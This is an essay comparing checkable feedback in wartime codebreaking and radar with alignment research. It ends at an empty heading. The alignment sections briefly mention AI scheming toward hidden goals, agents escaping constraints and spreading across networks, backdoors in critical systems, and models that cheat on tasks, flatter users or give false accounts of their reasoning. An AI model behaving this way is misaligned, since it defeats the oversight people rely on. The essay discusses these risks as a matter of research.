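# Checkable success in wartime codebreaking and radar compared with alignment research

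## The comparison and why it matters

Codebreakers in the Second World War could check whether their work had succeeded in a way that AI alignment researchers today cannot. At Bletchley Park, the country house where Britain attacked German ciphers, a clerk would set up a replica of Enigma, the German cipher machine, with a candidate setting and type in an intercepted message. If the setting was right, the letters that lit up made German. Copeland, in *Enigma*, puts the number of ways of setting up a three-wheel machine at more than a thousand million million, yet anyone who read German could recognise the right one on sight. An alignment researcher who finishes a study usually knows what the experiment showed, but no experiment the researcher can safely run will settle whether a future, more capable model will be any safer.

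The difference matters for how quickly outsiders can become useful. During the war, Britain and the United States brought many newcomers into codebreaking and radar, and they succeeded. Some people who worry about advanced AI would like to recruit newcomers to alignment research in the same way.

### The wartime recruits

Alastair Denniston was head of the Government Code and Cypher School, the British codebreaking agency. In 1937 and 1938 he recruited secretly, mostly at Oxford and Cambridge, to build an "emergency list" of "men of the Professor type". He relied on senior academics who had worked in codebreaking in 1914–18 and knew what sort of person to look for. The agency then gave the recruits short courses to provide, as Denniston recalled, "even a dim idea" of the work. In the days after Britain declared war in September 1939, about thirty people assembled at Bletchley Park, many of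 them from the list. By 1942 the agency was deciphering about 39,000 Enigma messages a month, and by 1945 it employed almost 9,000 people.

The thirty were a first contingent. *Bombes, Cribs and Colossi*, in the London Review of Books, puts the staff at about a hundred in 1939 and about seven thousand at the end of the war. Far fewer than 9,000 people invented new methods. Most of the 9,000 were not professors. Three quarters were women, according to Bletchley Park, the trust that now runs the site, and Copeland writes that the place had become "a veritable factory" by 1942.

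Radar drew on physicists. Nahum (2022) describes how Henry Tizard, the Air Ministry's scientific adviser, took the Cambridge physicist John Cockcroft to lunch in 1938, told him about some secret and troublesome new devices, and asked whether his laboratory, the Cavendish, would come in as "nursemaids" if war broke out. Nahum also quotes Cockcroft's later remark that "the whole school practically disappeared the first day of the war". According to Purbeck Radar, a local history group, Cockcroft arranged for about 80 university researchers to train in July and August 1939 at Chain Home, the line of radar stations on the east and south coasts. The physiologist A. V. Hill wrote to every university and compiled a register of some 7,000 scientists and their specialties. Radar and defence electronics eventually employed about 3,500 high-grade scientists and technicians in Britain. The American counterpart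 was the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded in 1940. According to *MIT Radiation Laboratory records, 1941-1991*, a catalogue entry from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the laboratory started with 30 physicists, had almost 3,900 people by late 1945, and designed almost half the radar deployed in the war.

Some recruits contributed very quickly. Alan Turing, a mathematical logician, started at Bletchley Park on 4 September 1939. By 1 November he and three colleagues were signing notes about a large codebreaking machine already under construction at a factory in Letchworth, and the first one arrived the following March. When he visited the exiled Polish codebreakers in France that winter, they treated him as a junior colleague new to the subject, though he had already devised the method on which the British machine relied.

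The recruits' speed owed something to the working methods they were given and the skills they already had, as well as to good feedback. Turing had been working on Enigma for some months before the war, and the Poles, who had been reading German Army traffic since 1933, had handed over the machine's internal wiring in July 1939. The physicists were used to building their own apparatus, so they could contribute to radar early. Not all of them found it easy, though. In an interview on Web of Stories, one remembered arriving from Manchester's physics department and being "utterly bewildered by the technology".

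### Alignment research and the hope of a surge

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people checking them. Much of their work is experimental and uses existing models. Some try to reduce how often a model cheats on tasks, flatters its user or gives a false account of its reasoning. Others study a model's internal workings, or reason theoretically about how a more powerful system might go wrong.

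The separate studies are meant to support a prediction. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the goal of a research programme as an overall safety assessment. This assessment estimates the probability that the next generation of AI is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate should show low risk and be calibrated, so that the stated probability can be trusted. The paper mainly warns that such an assessment could look compelling and still be wrong.

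Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) argues that the United States could plausibly face an AI-related security crisis within two to five years, such as an AI agent that escapes its constraints and spreads across networks, or a hidden backdoor in a system that runs critical infrastructure. The government would then need outside experts within days or weeks, but even its expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months. Its main proposal is a reserve corps of experts the government has already vetted and cleared. These reservists would already be specialists in AI security, so the plan speeds up their arrival but leaves open whether a good physicist or cryptographer could become one.

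*Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses the war as a model for expanding AI safety research. Vannevar Bush, who organised American wartime science, won President Roosevelt's backing and then personally recruited a handful of senior academics, who mobilised the rest of the physicists. The post urges AI safety funders to stop waiting for applications, work out which skills the field lacks, and offer grants that would move entire computer science groups from neighbouring subjects. Its example is the work of two cryptographers, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Researchers on AI verification have adopted their model of a cheating opponent, but the post reports no public sign that any safety funder had asked the two for more. It notes that the UK's Alignment Project, a research funding scheme, already pays for some cryptographers' work.

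*Manhattan project for aligned AI*, an online essay on the idea of a crash programme, is more doubtful. It argues that if such a project began in intellectual conditions like those when the essay was written, even very large sums of money would not be enough, because scientists would lack a common understanding of what the problem is. By contrast, everyone at Bletchley Park knew what a solved message looked like.

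### Checkable tasks, fuzzy tasks and five properties of feedback

Ground truth is the fact against which someone can check an answer. For the clerk with the replica Enigma, it was the message the German operator had typed. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something one wants to know but cannot measure. Alignment research relies largely on proxies, such as scores on honesty tests, readings from inside a model, or experiments on weaker and safer models. Someone then has to judge how much these results imply about the system that matters.

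A checkable task has clear criteria for success that competent people agree on. Examples include proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "crisp". A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. There is no sharp line between the two kinds, and a single job often involves both. A researcher who probes a model for bad behaviour may write checkable code, but choosing which behaviours to look for requires judgement.

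Fuzzy tasks can be easy. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though the rule for telling is hard to write down. Problems arise on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. On these tasks, a reviewer's approval does not show that an answer is correct, and training a person or an AI to win approval may only teach them to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

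Feedback can be good or bad in five separate respects, and one check can do well on some of them and badly on others.

Feedback is clear when competent people looking at the result agree on whether the attempt succeeded, and fast when the result arrives soon enough to shape the next attempt. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives business strategy as an example of slow feedback. A strategy either makes money or does not, but finding out can take so long that nobody sees many results.

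When feedback is cheap, people can try often. Many alignment experiments on existing models are affordable, but Carlsmith warns that costs could rise quickly if researchers had to compare different forms of pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, to find one that did not produce schemers.

Feedback is tied to the real goal when a test measures the result people want. Bowkis and colleagues use this to explain why research on making AI more capable has such tight feedback loops. Developers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat, and the score mostly measures what they were after. A test of honesty produces a score just as quickly, but that score describes how the model behaved in the test. Developers want to know how a model will behave in use, perhaps when it has a chance to do serious damage.

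The remaining property is that failure is survivable. A wrong Enigma setting gave gibberish, and the clerk went on to the next one. Science in general depends on being able to survive mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and they gave the idea up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, but they could safely be wrong in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this may not be true of alignment, because an overly optimistic assessment could put a misaligned system into use before anyone caught the error. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point more starkly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He says that young scientists normally start out optimistic, are repeatedly proved wrong, and end up as cynical veterans who can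 warn the next generation, but that nobody will be left to give that warning if the first major failure kills everybody.

The importance of survivability depends on how dangerous a misaligned superintelligence would be, which Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge is contested. The other four properties matter even if the danger is small, because newcomers learn slowly when their results are ambiguous, late, expensive or irrelevant.

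### The claim under test

The claim is that wartime recruits became good quickly because their work gave them feedback with these properties, and that outsiders entering alignment could not count on improving as fast because alignment lacks such feedback on its central question.

Yudkowsky's essay makes the argument most bluntly. He writes that "legible geniuses from other fields" earned their reputations where good results are easy to recognize right away, and that they might not do equally great work elsewhere. In alignment, he argues, they probably would not know where the real difficulties lie, and neither they nor the people paying them could tell good work from bad. He concedes that very talented people, especially those still in their twenties who have done the reading, have a better chance than somebody off the street. He offers no cases to support these claims, which is one reason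 to look at the wartime record.

The argument makes two predictions, one about how newcomers learn and one about how employers choose them. The Institute for Law & AI reports a similar hiring problem in government, where hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI specialists quickly. It proposes training the managers and recruiting others who know the field. That would help if the knowledge exists and the managers lack it. It would help much less if experts disagree about which work is good, and Carlsmith says they do disagree about existing alignment research.

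The claim could be wrong about the war, because wartime feedback may have been worse than people remember. By the middle of 1939, Dillwyn Knox, the veteran who led the British attack on Enigma before Turing joined it, had something like the Polish method for working out how operators had set their machines. He still could not decode the messages, because he had never found the pattern of wiring between the plug-board and the wheels. The pattern was alphabetical order, which the Pole Marian Rejewski had found by a lucky guess. Without it, Knox could not use readable German to test the rest of his work.

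The claim could also be wrong about alignment, where feedback may be better than the pessimists say. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a metric improves. In ordinary empirical science, they have to interpret the experiments, but they can test the predictions that follow from an interpretation with further experiments. They can check conceptual research only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith puts a good deal of alignment research in the first two groups, and he considers humanity's record of judging ordinary science fairly strong. He calls its record on conceptual research "pretty weak", and he includes in that category working out what the threats are and assembling the overall case that a system is safe. On that view, a newcomer's prospects would depend heavily on which part of the field they joined.

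## How a broken cipher proves itself

Codebreakers at Bletchley Park had to reduce an enormous number of possible Enigma settings to a handful. They guessed part of a message, used a machine to eliminate the settings that contradicted the guess, and tested the rest by hand. In the last test, a clerk typed the message into a replica Enigma to see whether German came out, and a wrong setting had practically no chance of passing.

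### From a guess to a key

The codebreakers called a guessed piece of a message a crib, and German habits supplied many of them. Copeland mentions weather stations that opened their reports with stock phrases, and a station that confirmed every evening that it had lit its beacons as ordered. The British also created some cribs. Erskine explains in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* that the Royal Air Force sometimes laid mines so that the Germans would have to announce when they had cleared the channel. The Germans often sent the announcement both on Enigma and in a simpler dockyard cipher, so once Bletchley had read the dockyard version, it had the text of the Enigma message.

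The codebreaker then had to work out which letters of the cipher text the crib matched. Enigma never enciphered a letter to itself, because a reflector sent the current back through the wheels by a different route. A codebreaker could therefore slide ZUSTAND ("situation") along the cipher text and reject every position where a letter lined up with the same letter. Against the cipher letters BIMQERP, for example, ZUSTAND has no clash and may be in the right place. A seven-letter crib in a wrong place passes this test by chance about three times in four. A 25-letter crib passes only a little more than one time in three, so long cribs were easier to place.

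The next step was the bombe, a machine that Turing designed and Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, improved. The mature version held 36 replica Enigmas without plugboards. For each wheel order, it turned them through all 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 positions. The German Army and Air Force had 60 possible wheel orders, and the Navy, which had eight wheels to choose from, had 336.

The plug-board was the hard part. It swapped pairs of letters before the current reached the wheels and again after it left them. *The US 6812 Bombe Report 1944* (1945), the manual of the 6812th Signal Security Detachment, an American Army unit that ran bombes, gives the number of possible plug-board arrangements as about 150 million million. Turing avoided trying them all by looking for loops in the match between crib and cipher text. In one of his examples, the letter E in the crib lines up with A in the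 cipher text at position 2 and again at position 5. Suppose the plug-board swaps E with an unknown letter, x. If the wheels are in the right position, feeding x into them at position 2 must produce A's partner on the plug-board, and feeding that letter in at position 5 must produce x again. If no letter returns to itself in this way, the wheels are in the wrong position, whatever the plug-board arrangement.

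One loop lets many wrong positions through, and Turing's design generally needed a crib with three or more loops. Welchman added a board of wiring that also used the fact that if the plug-board swaps A with E, it swaps E with A. A wheel position that implied one swap without the other had to be wrong. Wilcox (2024) reports in *Solving the Enigma*, a US National Security Agency history, that this board and Turing's circuits together cut the possible settings from thousands to a few. When the bombe reached a position it could not rule out, it halted, and the codebreakers called this a stop.

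The American manual describes how a checker could test a stop without reading any German. The checker took the wheel setting and one suggested plug-board pair, worked through the letters of the crib on a small machine with wheels, keys and lamps, and wrote down the implied partner of each letter. If two letters had the same partner, the stop was usually wrong. If A's partner was B but B's partner was some other letter, the bombe should not have stopped at all, and the checker called a technician. The promising stops went to Hut 6, the section that attacked Army and Air Force Enigma.

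When a wheel order produced no good stop, the operators deliberately made the bombe stop by taking out a drum, which removed one link of the crib. The checker then confirmed that the resulting stop failed at exactly that link. Because this routine test had a known answer, the operators could tell whether a run without a good stop meant that the key was elsewhere or that the machine was faulty.

For the final test, someone set up a replica Enigma, or a British Typex machine that could imitate one, and typed in the rest of the cipher text. The search had used only the letters under the crib, so a false setting could fit those by luck, but it was very unlikely to fit the rest too. If the remaining letters came out as German, at least until the middle or left-hand wheel moved, the codebreakers had the right wheel positions.

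The codebreakers learned much less from a failed search than from a successful one. The crib might be wrong, or in the wrong place, or the middle wheel might have turned while the German operator was typing it. Testing each possibility took more runs.

Wilcox says that plugging up a British bombe took 35 to 50 minutes and changing the wheel order took another ten. By Erskine's figures, a search of 60 wheel orders took about 17 hours, or 17 minutes per order. At that rate, one machine would have needed about four days to test all 336 naval orders. But the German Navy changed its wheel order only every two days, so on the second day codebreakers with a crib would need a single run of less than twenty minutes. By the spring of 1944 they were using faster American machines and finding the U-boats' daily key after an average delay of twelve hours. The American Army unit alone found 425 keys between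 February 1944 and May 1945, or nearly one a day.

### Why a wrong key so rarely gives sensible text

*Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, by the American mathematician Claude Shannon, began as a confidential report in 1946. It explains how much cipher text a codebreaker needs before only one solution remains. The amount depends on how predictable the language is. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent of one another, each would carry about 4.7 bits of information. English letters carry perhaps 1.5 bits, because a reader can often guess the next letter, such as the u after a q. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the language's redundancy, D.

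Lin (2024), in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, sets out the count that follows. There are about 2^(4.7n) strings of n letters, and roughly 2^(1.5n) of them are sensible English. Suppose that a wrong key turns the cipher text into a random string. The chance that the string happens to be sensible is then 2^(−3.2n), or 2^(−nD). If there are 2^H equally likely keys, where H is the key's entropy in bits, the expected number of wrong keys that still give sensible text is about

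2^(H − nD).

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for the same other letter throughout. The key is one of 26! alphabets, so its entropy, H, is about 88.4 bits. For a message of n letters, with D the redundancy of English in bits per letter, the expected number of wrong keys that give sensible English is about 2^(H − nD). At 15 letters, H − nD is about 40, which leaves around 10^12 wrong keys. Each further letter divides that number by about nine. Some 20 million wrong keys remain at 20 letters, and the expected number falls below one at 28 letters and to about 10^−12 at 40. Shannon called H/D, the message length at which the expected number reaches one, the unicity distance.

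The formula is an approximation, and Shannon compared it with experience. Allowing for short messages that don't use the whole alphabet, he estimated about 27 letters. He reported that in practice people could usually find several solutions to a 20-letter message, while a 30-letter message nearly always had only one.

Lin tested the formula on every passage of a given length in six English novels. For more than 99% of the 2.8 million 18-letter passages, no other passage in the collection could have produced the same cipher text. Part of the gap arises because the formula counts possible keys, while a reader needs only the message. An 18-letter passage leaves at least eight letters of the alphabet unused, so at least 40,320 keys give the same reading. Lin's hypothetical codebreaker also has an easier job than Shannon's, since the message must come from one of six known books. Shannon's 20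 to 30 letters is the safer guide for someone who has to consider anything a person might write in English.

Shannon concluded from this that a solution is trustworthy if the solved text is much longer than the unicity distance, and highly suspicious if it is about as long or shorter. The rule helps in judging the hidden messages that people have long claimed to find in Shakespeare's plays and similar texts, sometimes by methods so elaborate that they may have read the solution into the text themselves.

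Enigma messages were normally well past that point. The American manual gives the number of settings as about 150 million million million, or roughly 67 bits. If German is about as redundant as English, the unicity distance is about 21 letters. For a message of 100 letters, the expected number of false solutions is around 10^−76.

A nearly correct key also helped the codebreakers, because it gave partly readable text rather than random letters. When the Poles had found the wheel settings but not the plugs, their replica produced recognisable German with wrong letters scattered through it. They could tell from the German that they were close, and from the wrong letters which plugs to change.

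### Adding up weak evidence

Codebreakers often had to choose between possibilities before they could produce any readable text. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that reached the public long after Turing's death, explains how they could weigh the clues. The method rests on what Turing called the factor principle, which is Bayes' theorem written in terms of odds:

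odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

The fraction in brackets is the factor. Because a problem might involve thousands of factors, Turing added their logarithms instead of multiplying the factors themselves. The unit was the deciban, named after the town of Banbury. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and one deciban multiplies them by about 1.26.

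In Turing's worked example, a man has died, and the theory is that he died of heart failure, as one man in five does. The odds before any other evidence are therefore 1 to 4, or about −6 decibans. Turing then adds three facts about the man and invents statistics for them.

| Evidence | Chance if heart failure | Chance if another cause | Factor | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 4.3 |
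| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10 |

The evidence adds up to 18.1 decibans. Subtracting the initial 6 leaves 12.1, which Turing calls "12.1 deciban up on evens", or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

The sum is valid only if the three facts are independent once the cause of death is known. Turing explains that among men who died of heart failure, sleeping on the ground floor must not make dying in bed any more likely, and the same must hold among men who died of other causes. But a frail man might sleep downstairs and also be more likely to die in bed. Adding both scores would then count his frailty twice and make the conclusion look stronger than it is.

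Turing applied the method to the Vigenère cipher, which shifts letters along the alphabet by amounts set by a repeating keyword. All the letters in one column of the message have the same shift, so there are only 26 keys to compare for each column. Turing tried one key on a column of nine letters and got C, Q, W, three S's, O, A and V. He scored each letter against a count of 1,000 letters of English. The S's raised the key's score, but the single Q lowered it by 13 decibans, enough to divide the odds by twenty. Overall the score fell by 8.5 decibans. Turing noted that the letters were not quite independent but thought that treating them as independent was a useful approximation.

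Scoring a key is a weaker check than seeing a page of German, but the codebreaker could still find out whether it had worked, because a key that scored well eventually had to make the message readable. Turing observed that, with all the traffic and unlimited calculation, one key would normally have a probability of almost 1.

### Working out an unknown cipher

All this assumes the codebreaker knows what kind of cipher the enemy is using. Turing opens the paper by warning that probability is "of rather less value" for identifying an unknown type of cipher, although it can be used to decide between definite rival theories.

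In one of Turing's examples, three messages of a new kind arrive, and each has V as its 17th letter and G as its 18th. Turing guesses that, before the messages were seen, the odds that the cipher had a rule requiring these letters were about 1 in 5,000,000. Without such a rule, the chance of this pair appearing in all three messages is about 1 in 309 million. Given the messages, the odds therefore become about 60 to 1 in favour of a rule.

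Turing then calls the argument "to some extent fallacious", because it allows only two possibilities, a permanent rule or pure chance. The rule might hold for that day only, or the cipher might be a simple substitution in which VG stands for a common pair such as TH. The list of possible theories has no end, and Turing advises readers to remember "the possibility of there being other theories not yet suggested". The best theory on the list could therefore score well and still be wrong, whereas in the Vigenère problem one of the 26 keys had to be right.

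Shannon suggested that an analyst who does not know which of several ciphers the enemy is using can treat the choice as part of the key and give each cipher an initial probability. Identifying the cipher then becomes part of a larger search for the key. But he conceded that an analyst cannot assign a probability to an entirely new system before discovering it. Alignment researchers face a similar problem when they ask why a model behaved well in a test, because they have no complete list of possible explanations.

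Diagnosing the Lorenz machine, which Bletchley's codebreakers called Tunny, could feel different from finding an Enigma key. The machine enciphered German Army teleprinter traffic by adding a stream of key letters to the message. On 30 August 1941 a German operator sent two versions of a message, each about 4,000 letters long, on the same settings. Tutte's 1998 lecture *FISH and I* explains how Colonel John Tiltman read them. Subtracting one cipher text from the other cancelled the key and left a mixture of the two messages. Tiltman could then guess a word in one version and check whether sensible text appeared in the other. This part of the work had a clear check and produced about 4,000 letters of pure key.

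The Research Section now had a long string of key letters, with no German in it to recognise, and wanted to know what sort of machine had made it. For about three months the section made no progress. It had concentrated on the idea that each of the five streams in the teleprinter code was a sum of patterns with short periods. The idea was wrong, but the section could not tell from its failure to find the patterns whether the idea or the search was at fault.

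The section then gave the key to William Tutte, who tried a method from his training course, which was to write a stream out in rows of equal length and look for patterns that repeat from one row to the next. The messages' opening letters suggested periods of 23 or 25, so he tried both at once with rows of 23 × 25 = 575. He had little faith in this and mainly wanted to look busy. The columns showed nothing unusual, but he noticed many repeats running diagonally, so rows of 574 would fit better. Rows of 41, a factor of 574, fitted better still. The stream was the sum of two patterns, one from a wheel with 41 positions that moved regularly and one from a wheel with 43 positions that sometimes stood still. The whole section then analysed the other four streams and worked out the structure of a twelve-wheel machine that nobody at Bletchley had seen.

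Colleagues thought Tutte had enjoyed "undeserved good luck". He pointed out that the fifth stream did contain a wheel of 23 positions, so the same method, applied patiently, would eventually have worked. The Germans had also made two serious mistakes: they sent the long repeated message and chose poor patterns for some of the wheels. Tutte thought they would have got away with either one alone. His method failed on another 1,000 letters of key that the codebreakers obtained early in 1942, because the Germans had corrected the patterns.

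Once the section knew the machine's structure, it could test its theory on other traffic, and in time it read many more messages. Even then, a correct setting did not always stand out as it did with Enigma. Tutte later devised a statistical way to set the first two wheels, which had 41 × 31 = 1,271 possible joint positions. At the right position, a certain pattern in the cipher text would agree with the wheels up to 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. An excess that large is unmistakable in 4,000 letters, but in 400 letters about 30 of the wrong positions would agree as often by chance.

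Knowing how a cipher worked did not guarantee that codebreakers could read it. Bletchley worked out how a German Air Force teleprinter cipher called Sturgeon operated, but Tutte recalled that the codebreakers there never thought of a way to use that knowledge to read its messages.

### When the right key does not give plain German

Testing a key by looking for German works only if the right key produces German. The German Navy shortened many signals with code books before enciphering them, so the correct Enigma setting produced groups of code. Wilcox reports that cryptanalysts decoded such passages with a captured or reconstructed book. A captured book gives the meaning of each group, while a reconstructed one contains guesses of varying strength. If a group appears in fifty messages, its supposed meaning has to make sense in all fifty, but a guess about a group that appears twice has barely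 been tested. A sentence decoded with a partly recovered book can therefore have a verb that is certain and a noun that is doubtful.

German operators enciphered officer-only naval signals twice, with different plug-board connections, so someone with the correct general key for the day still saw gibberish. Hut 8, Bletchley's naval Enigma section, often needed a week or more to break these signals, and Erskine writes that it seldom if ever broke the similar ones for senior staff.

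People could also agree on every word of a decrypt and still be unsure what it referred to. On 28 May 1943 Phil Bochicchio, a US Navy machinist's mate, did an operational test run on the Navy's first bombe in Dayton, Ohio. He did not know what the numbers on the printout meant. He ran the machine again and got the same numbers, and then a colleague got them on a second machine. A few days later a senior codebreaker in Washington replied that "that one hit paid for the entire project". The sailors later learned that the numbers gave a setting used to decrypt a message about U-boats refuelling at sea, and that the Allies had sunk three submarines as a result. Wilcox adds that nobody can now verify which submarines the message described, and that people still debate how much radio intelligence contributed to the sinkings that summer.

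### The U-boat blackout of 1942

On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to a four-wheel Enigma and a new cipher, which Bletchley called Shark. Bletchley could not read their traffic again until 13 December. A clerk could have tested any proposed setting as easily as before, but the codebreakers had no practical way of finding settings to test.

Bletchley already understood the machine. In December 1941 a U-boat had used the fourth wheel too early and then repeated the same message with only three, and Bletchley had worked out the new wheel's wiring from the pair. But it lacked cribs, because the U-boats had also adopted a new edition of the code book for short weather reports, which had previously supplied many of them. The fourth wheel also lengthened the search. It had 26 positions, so a search of 60 wheel orders that used to take 17 hours on a three-wheel bombe would have taken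 442 hours, or more than 18 days.

On 30 October 1942, Anthony Fasson, Colin Grazier and Tommy Brown of the Royal Navy took the new weather code book and a second signal book from the German submarine U-559 before it sank in the Mediterranean. Fasson and Grazier drowned. With the weather book, Hut 8 had cribs again, but it still needed hundreds of bombe runs to discover that the U-boats left the fourth wheel in a neutral position when they sent weather reports, because the shore weather stations had only three-wheel machines. This brought the search back down to about 17 hours. Bletchley could read the cipher again, and on 13 December it sent the Admiralty the positions of more than a dozen U-boats.

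Erskine judges that without the captured books Shark would have stayed unbroken at least until four-wheel bombes arrived in June 1943. Even after the break, access depended on cribs. When the Germans replaced the weather book again on 10 March 1943, Bletchley feared another blackout of several months. It recovered in nine days by using U-boats' reports of convoy sightings, which it could reconstruct with the second captured book. In July and August, some keys still took up to 26 days to find. From September, with many more American bombes coming into service, the codebreakers generally had the key within 24 hours.

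## How a radar set was tested, and when its screen misled

Radar engineers could know the right answer before a test began. They asked a pilot to fly an agreed course, watched the screen to see whether the aircraft appeared, and noted its distance when it did. Then they changed the radar set and asked for the same flight again.

Wartime radar sets sent out short pulses of radio waves and picked up the echoes. The delay gives the distance. For example, an echo from an aircraft 13 kilometres away comes back after about 87 millionths of a second. Receivers also produce random electrical noise, which can hide a weak echo.

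### Daventry, February 1935

British radar began early in 1935, when the Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the Radio Research Station at Slough, whether a radio "death ray" could disable an aircraft or its pilot. It could not, but his assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that an aircraft would reflect radio waves strongly enough for a receiver on the ground to detect it.

Austin (1999), in *Precursors to Radar*, reconstructs the calculation. A bomber's metal wings, about 25 metres across, would act as an aerial for waves twice that length. If the bomber was 6 kilometres up and 6 kilometres away, each ampere in the transmitting aerial would produce a reflected field of about 15 microvolts per metre at the ground. Broadcasting stations of the time used about 15 amperes, which would give roughly 230 microvolts per metre. Watson-Watt allowed generously for losses and told the ministry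 to expect about 100 microvolts per metre, which existing receivers could easily detect. He was still "nervous as to whether we have not got a factor of ten wrong", though he thought even such an error would not be fatal.

The ministry received the first draft on 12 February and wanted a demonstration. On 26 February, Watson-Watt and Wilkins took a receiver to a field near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry. The National Physical Laboratory had used the receiver to study the upper atmosphere, according to Science Museum Group's *Storage box for radar apparatus used by R Watson Watt in 1935*. The two men adjusted it to cancel the direct signal from the transmitter, so that the trace on the screen would move only if something reflected the waves. A Heyford bomber then flew back and forth through the beam.

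The screen showed nothing on the first pass. IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015), drawing on a later article by Austin, explains that the aircraft was well east of its planned route. On the next two passes it came closer and the trace beat rhythmically. The observers estimated that they could follow the bomber for about eight miles. Austin's earlier paper says that everything went exactly to plan, but the blank first pass makes the trial a better illustration of why a known course matters, because anyone who knew that the aircraft was out of position had no reason to blame the apparatus.

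Scanlan recalls in *Chain Home Radar* that the whole experiment took less than 24 hours from the party's arrival on site. But the BBC's transmission was continuous, so there were no pulses to time and the eight miles was only an estimate. By 24 July the team could photograph echoes on a screen. Watson-Watt, in *British Radar in WW2*, reproduces a photograph from that day's trial, which picked up the planned target and also some aircraft that nobody had arranged. An unexpected echo could be a fault or a real aircraft, and the team could not tell which from the flight plan.

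The radar scientist R. Hanbury Brown, then a junior member of the team, called the first attempt to demonstrate radar for air defence, in 1936, "almost disastrous". But the engineers could see that it had gone badly, and they had three years to fix the problems before the war.

### Microwaves on a roof, 1940–41

The Radiation Laboratory at MIT went through the same cycle with waves about ten centimetres long. Short waves allow a small aerial to form a narrow beam, which made them attractive for aircraft. By December 1940, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the staff were testing a primitive set with two dishes on the roof of Building 6.

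Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022) reports that the two-dish set was working by early January. A fighter had room for only one dish, so the engineers needed a very fast switch that would shield the receiver while the transmitter sent its pulse, then reconnect it in time for the echo. By February they had solved the problem and were tracking aircraft with a single dish. By March they had shrunk the equipment enough to install it in a B-18 bomber. The Army had supplied the bomber and, as Google Arts & Culture notes, fitted it with a plastic nose that let the waves through. On the first flight the crew detected another aircraft, then on a whim tried ships and submarines and detected those too.

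In the autumn of 1940, a British radar set on the coast at Swanage, using ten-centimetre waves, detected a surfaced submarine 11 kilometres away (University of Edinburgh, 2024). The magnetron, the valve that generated the waves, produced 3 kilowatts in an early version made by the British company GEC. Its output later rose to 15 kilowatts and then, in 1941, to more than 100 (University of Edinburgh, 2024).

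Detection range rises much more slowly than the power in those figures. The waves spread out on the way to the target and again on the way back, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. Doubling the range takes sixteen times the power, and going from 3 to 100 kilowatts multiplies the range by about 2.4 if nothing else changes. Engineers could measure power on a bench, but they had to fly an aircraft to find out how much range the extra power had added.

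### One threshold, two kinds of error

Somebody has to decide how strong a flicker on a radar screen must be before it is reported as an aircraft. Suppose the strength of the signal at one spot on the screen is a number that averages 0 when there is only noise and 3 when there is a target. In both cases it varies around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1. The operator reports a target whenever the number is above some threshold.

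At a threshold of 2, the operator detects about 84% of targets and misses those whose signal falls more than one standard deviation below average. Noise causes a false alarm about 2.3% of the time, when it reaches two standard deviations above its own average. Moving the threshold changes both figures.

| Threshold | Targets detected | Targets missed | False alarms when no target is there |
|---|---|---|---|
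| 1 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0.13% |

Changing the threshold cannot improve both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Improving both requires a better set or a more skilled operator, either of which can widen the gap between the averages with and without a target. Psychologists call this gap, measured in standard deviations, sensitivity or d′, and in the example it is 3. If engineers raised the target's average to 4, a threshold of 2 would detect 97.7% of targets with no extra false alarms. An engineer who hears that a new set detects more aircraft also needs to know its false-alarm rate, because the operators may only have lowered their threshold.

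The right threshold also depends on how rare targets are. Suppose an operator takes 1,000 looks and a target is present in ten of them. At a threshold of 2, the operator detects about eight targets and raises about 23 false alarms, so only about a quarter of the reports are correct. At a threshold of 3, about four reports in five are correct, but the operator misses half the targets.

### Why misses were hard to count

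False alarms were usually discovered when fighters took off and found an empty sky. Misses were harder to discover, because a blank screen could mean either that the sea was empty or that a submarine had gone undetected. Counting misses required separate evidence that a target had been there, such as a lookout's sighting, a decrypted message or a torpedoed ship. For a long time, there was little such evidence about the accuracy of night bombing.

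On a test flight, the crew could check the radar against a target they knew was there, but a patrol did not automatically provide such a check. Signals Museum records that on 1 March 1943 two Wellington bombers took off from Chivenor in Devon on the first patrol of the Bay of Biscay with a new ten-centimetre radar for finding submarines. Operators first detected a submarine with it on the night of 17 March, at a range of nine miles. Until then, the crews could tell that the equipment was running, but a blank screen gave them no way to tell how many submarines they had missed.

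### Mackworth's clock

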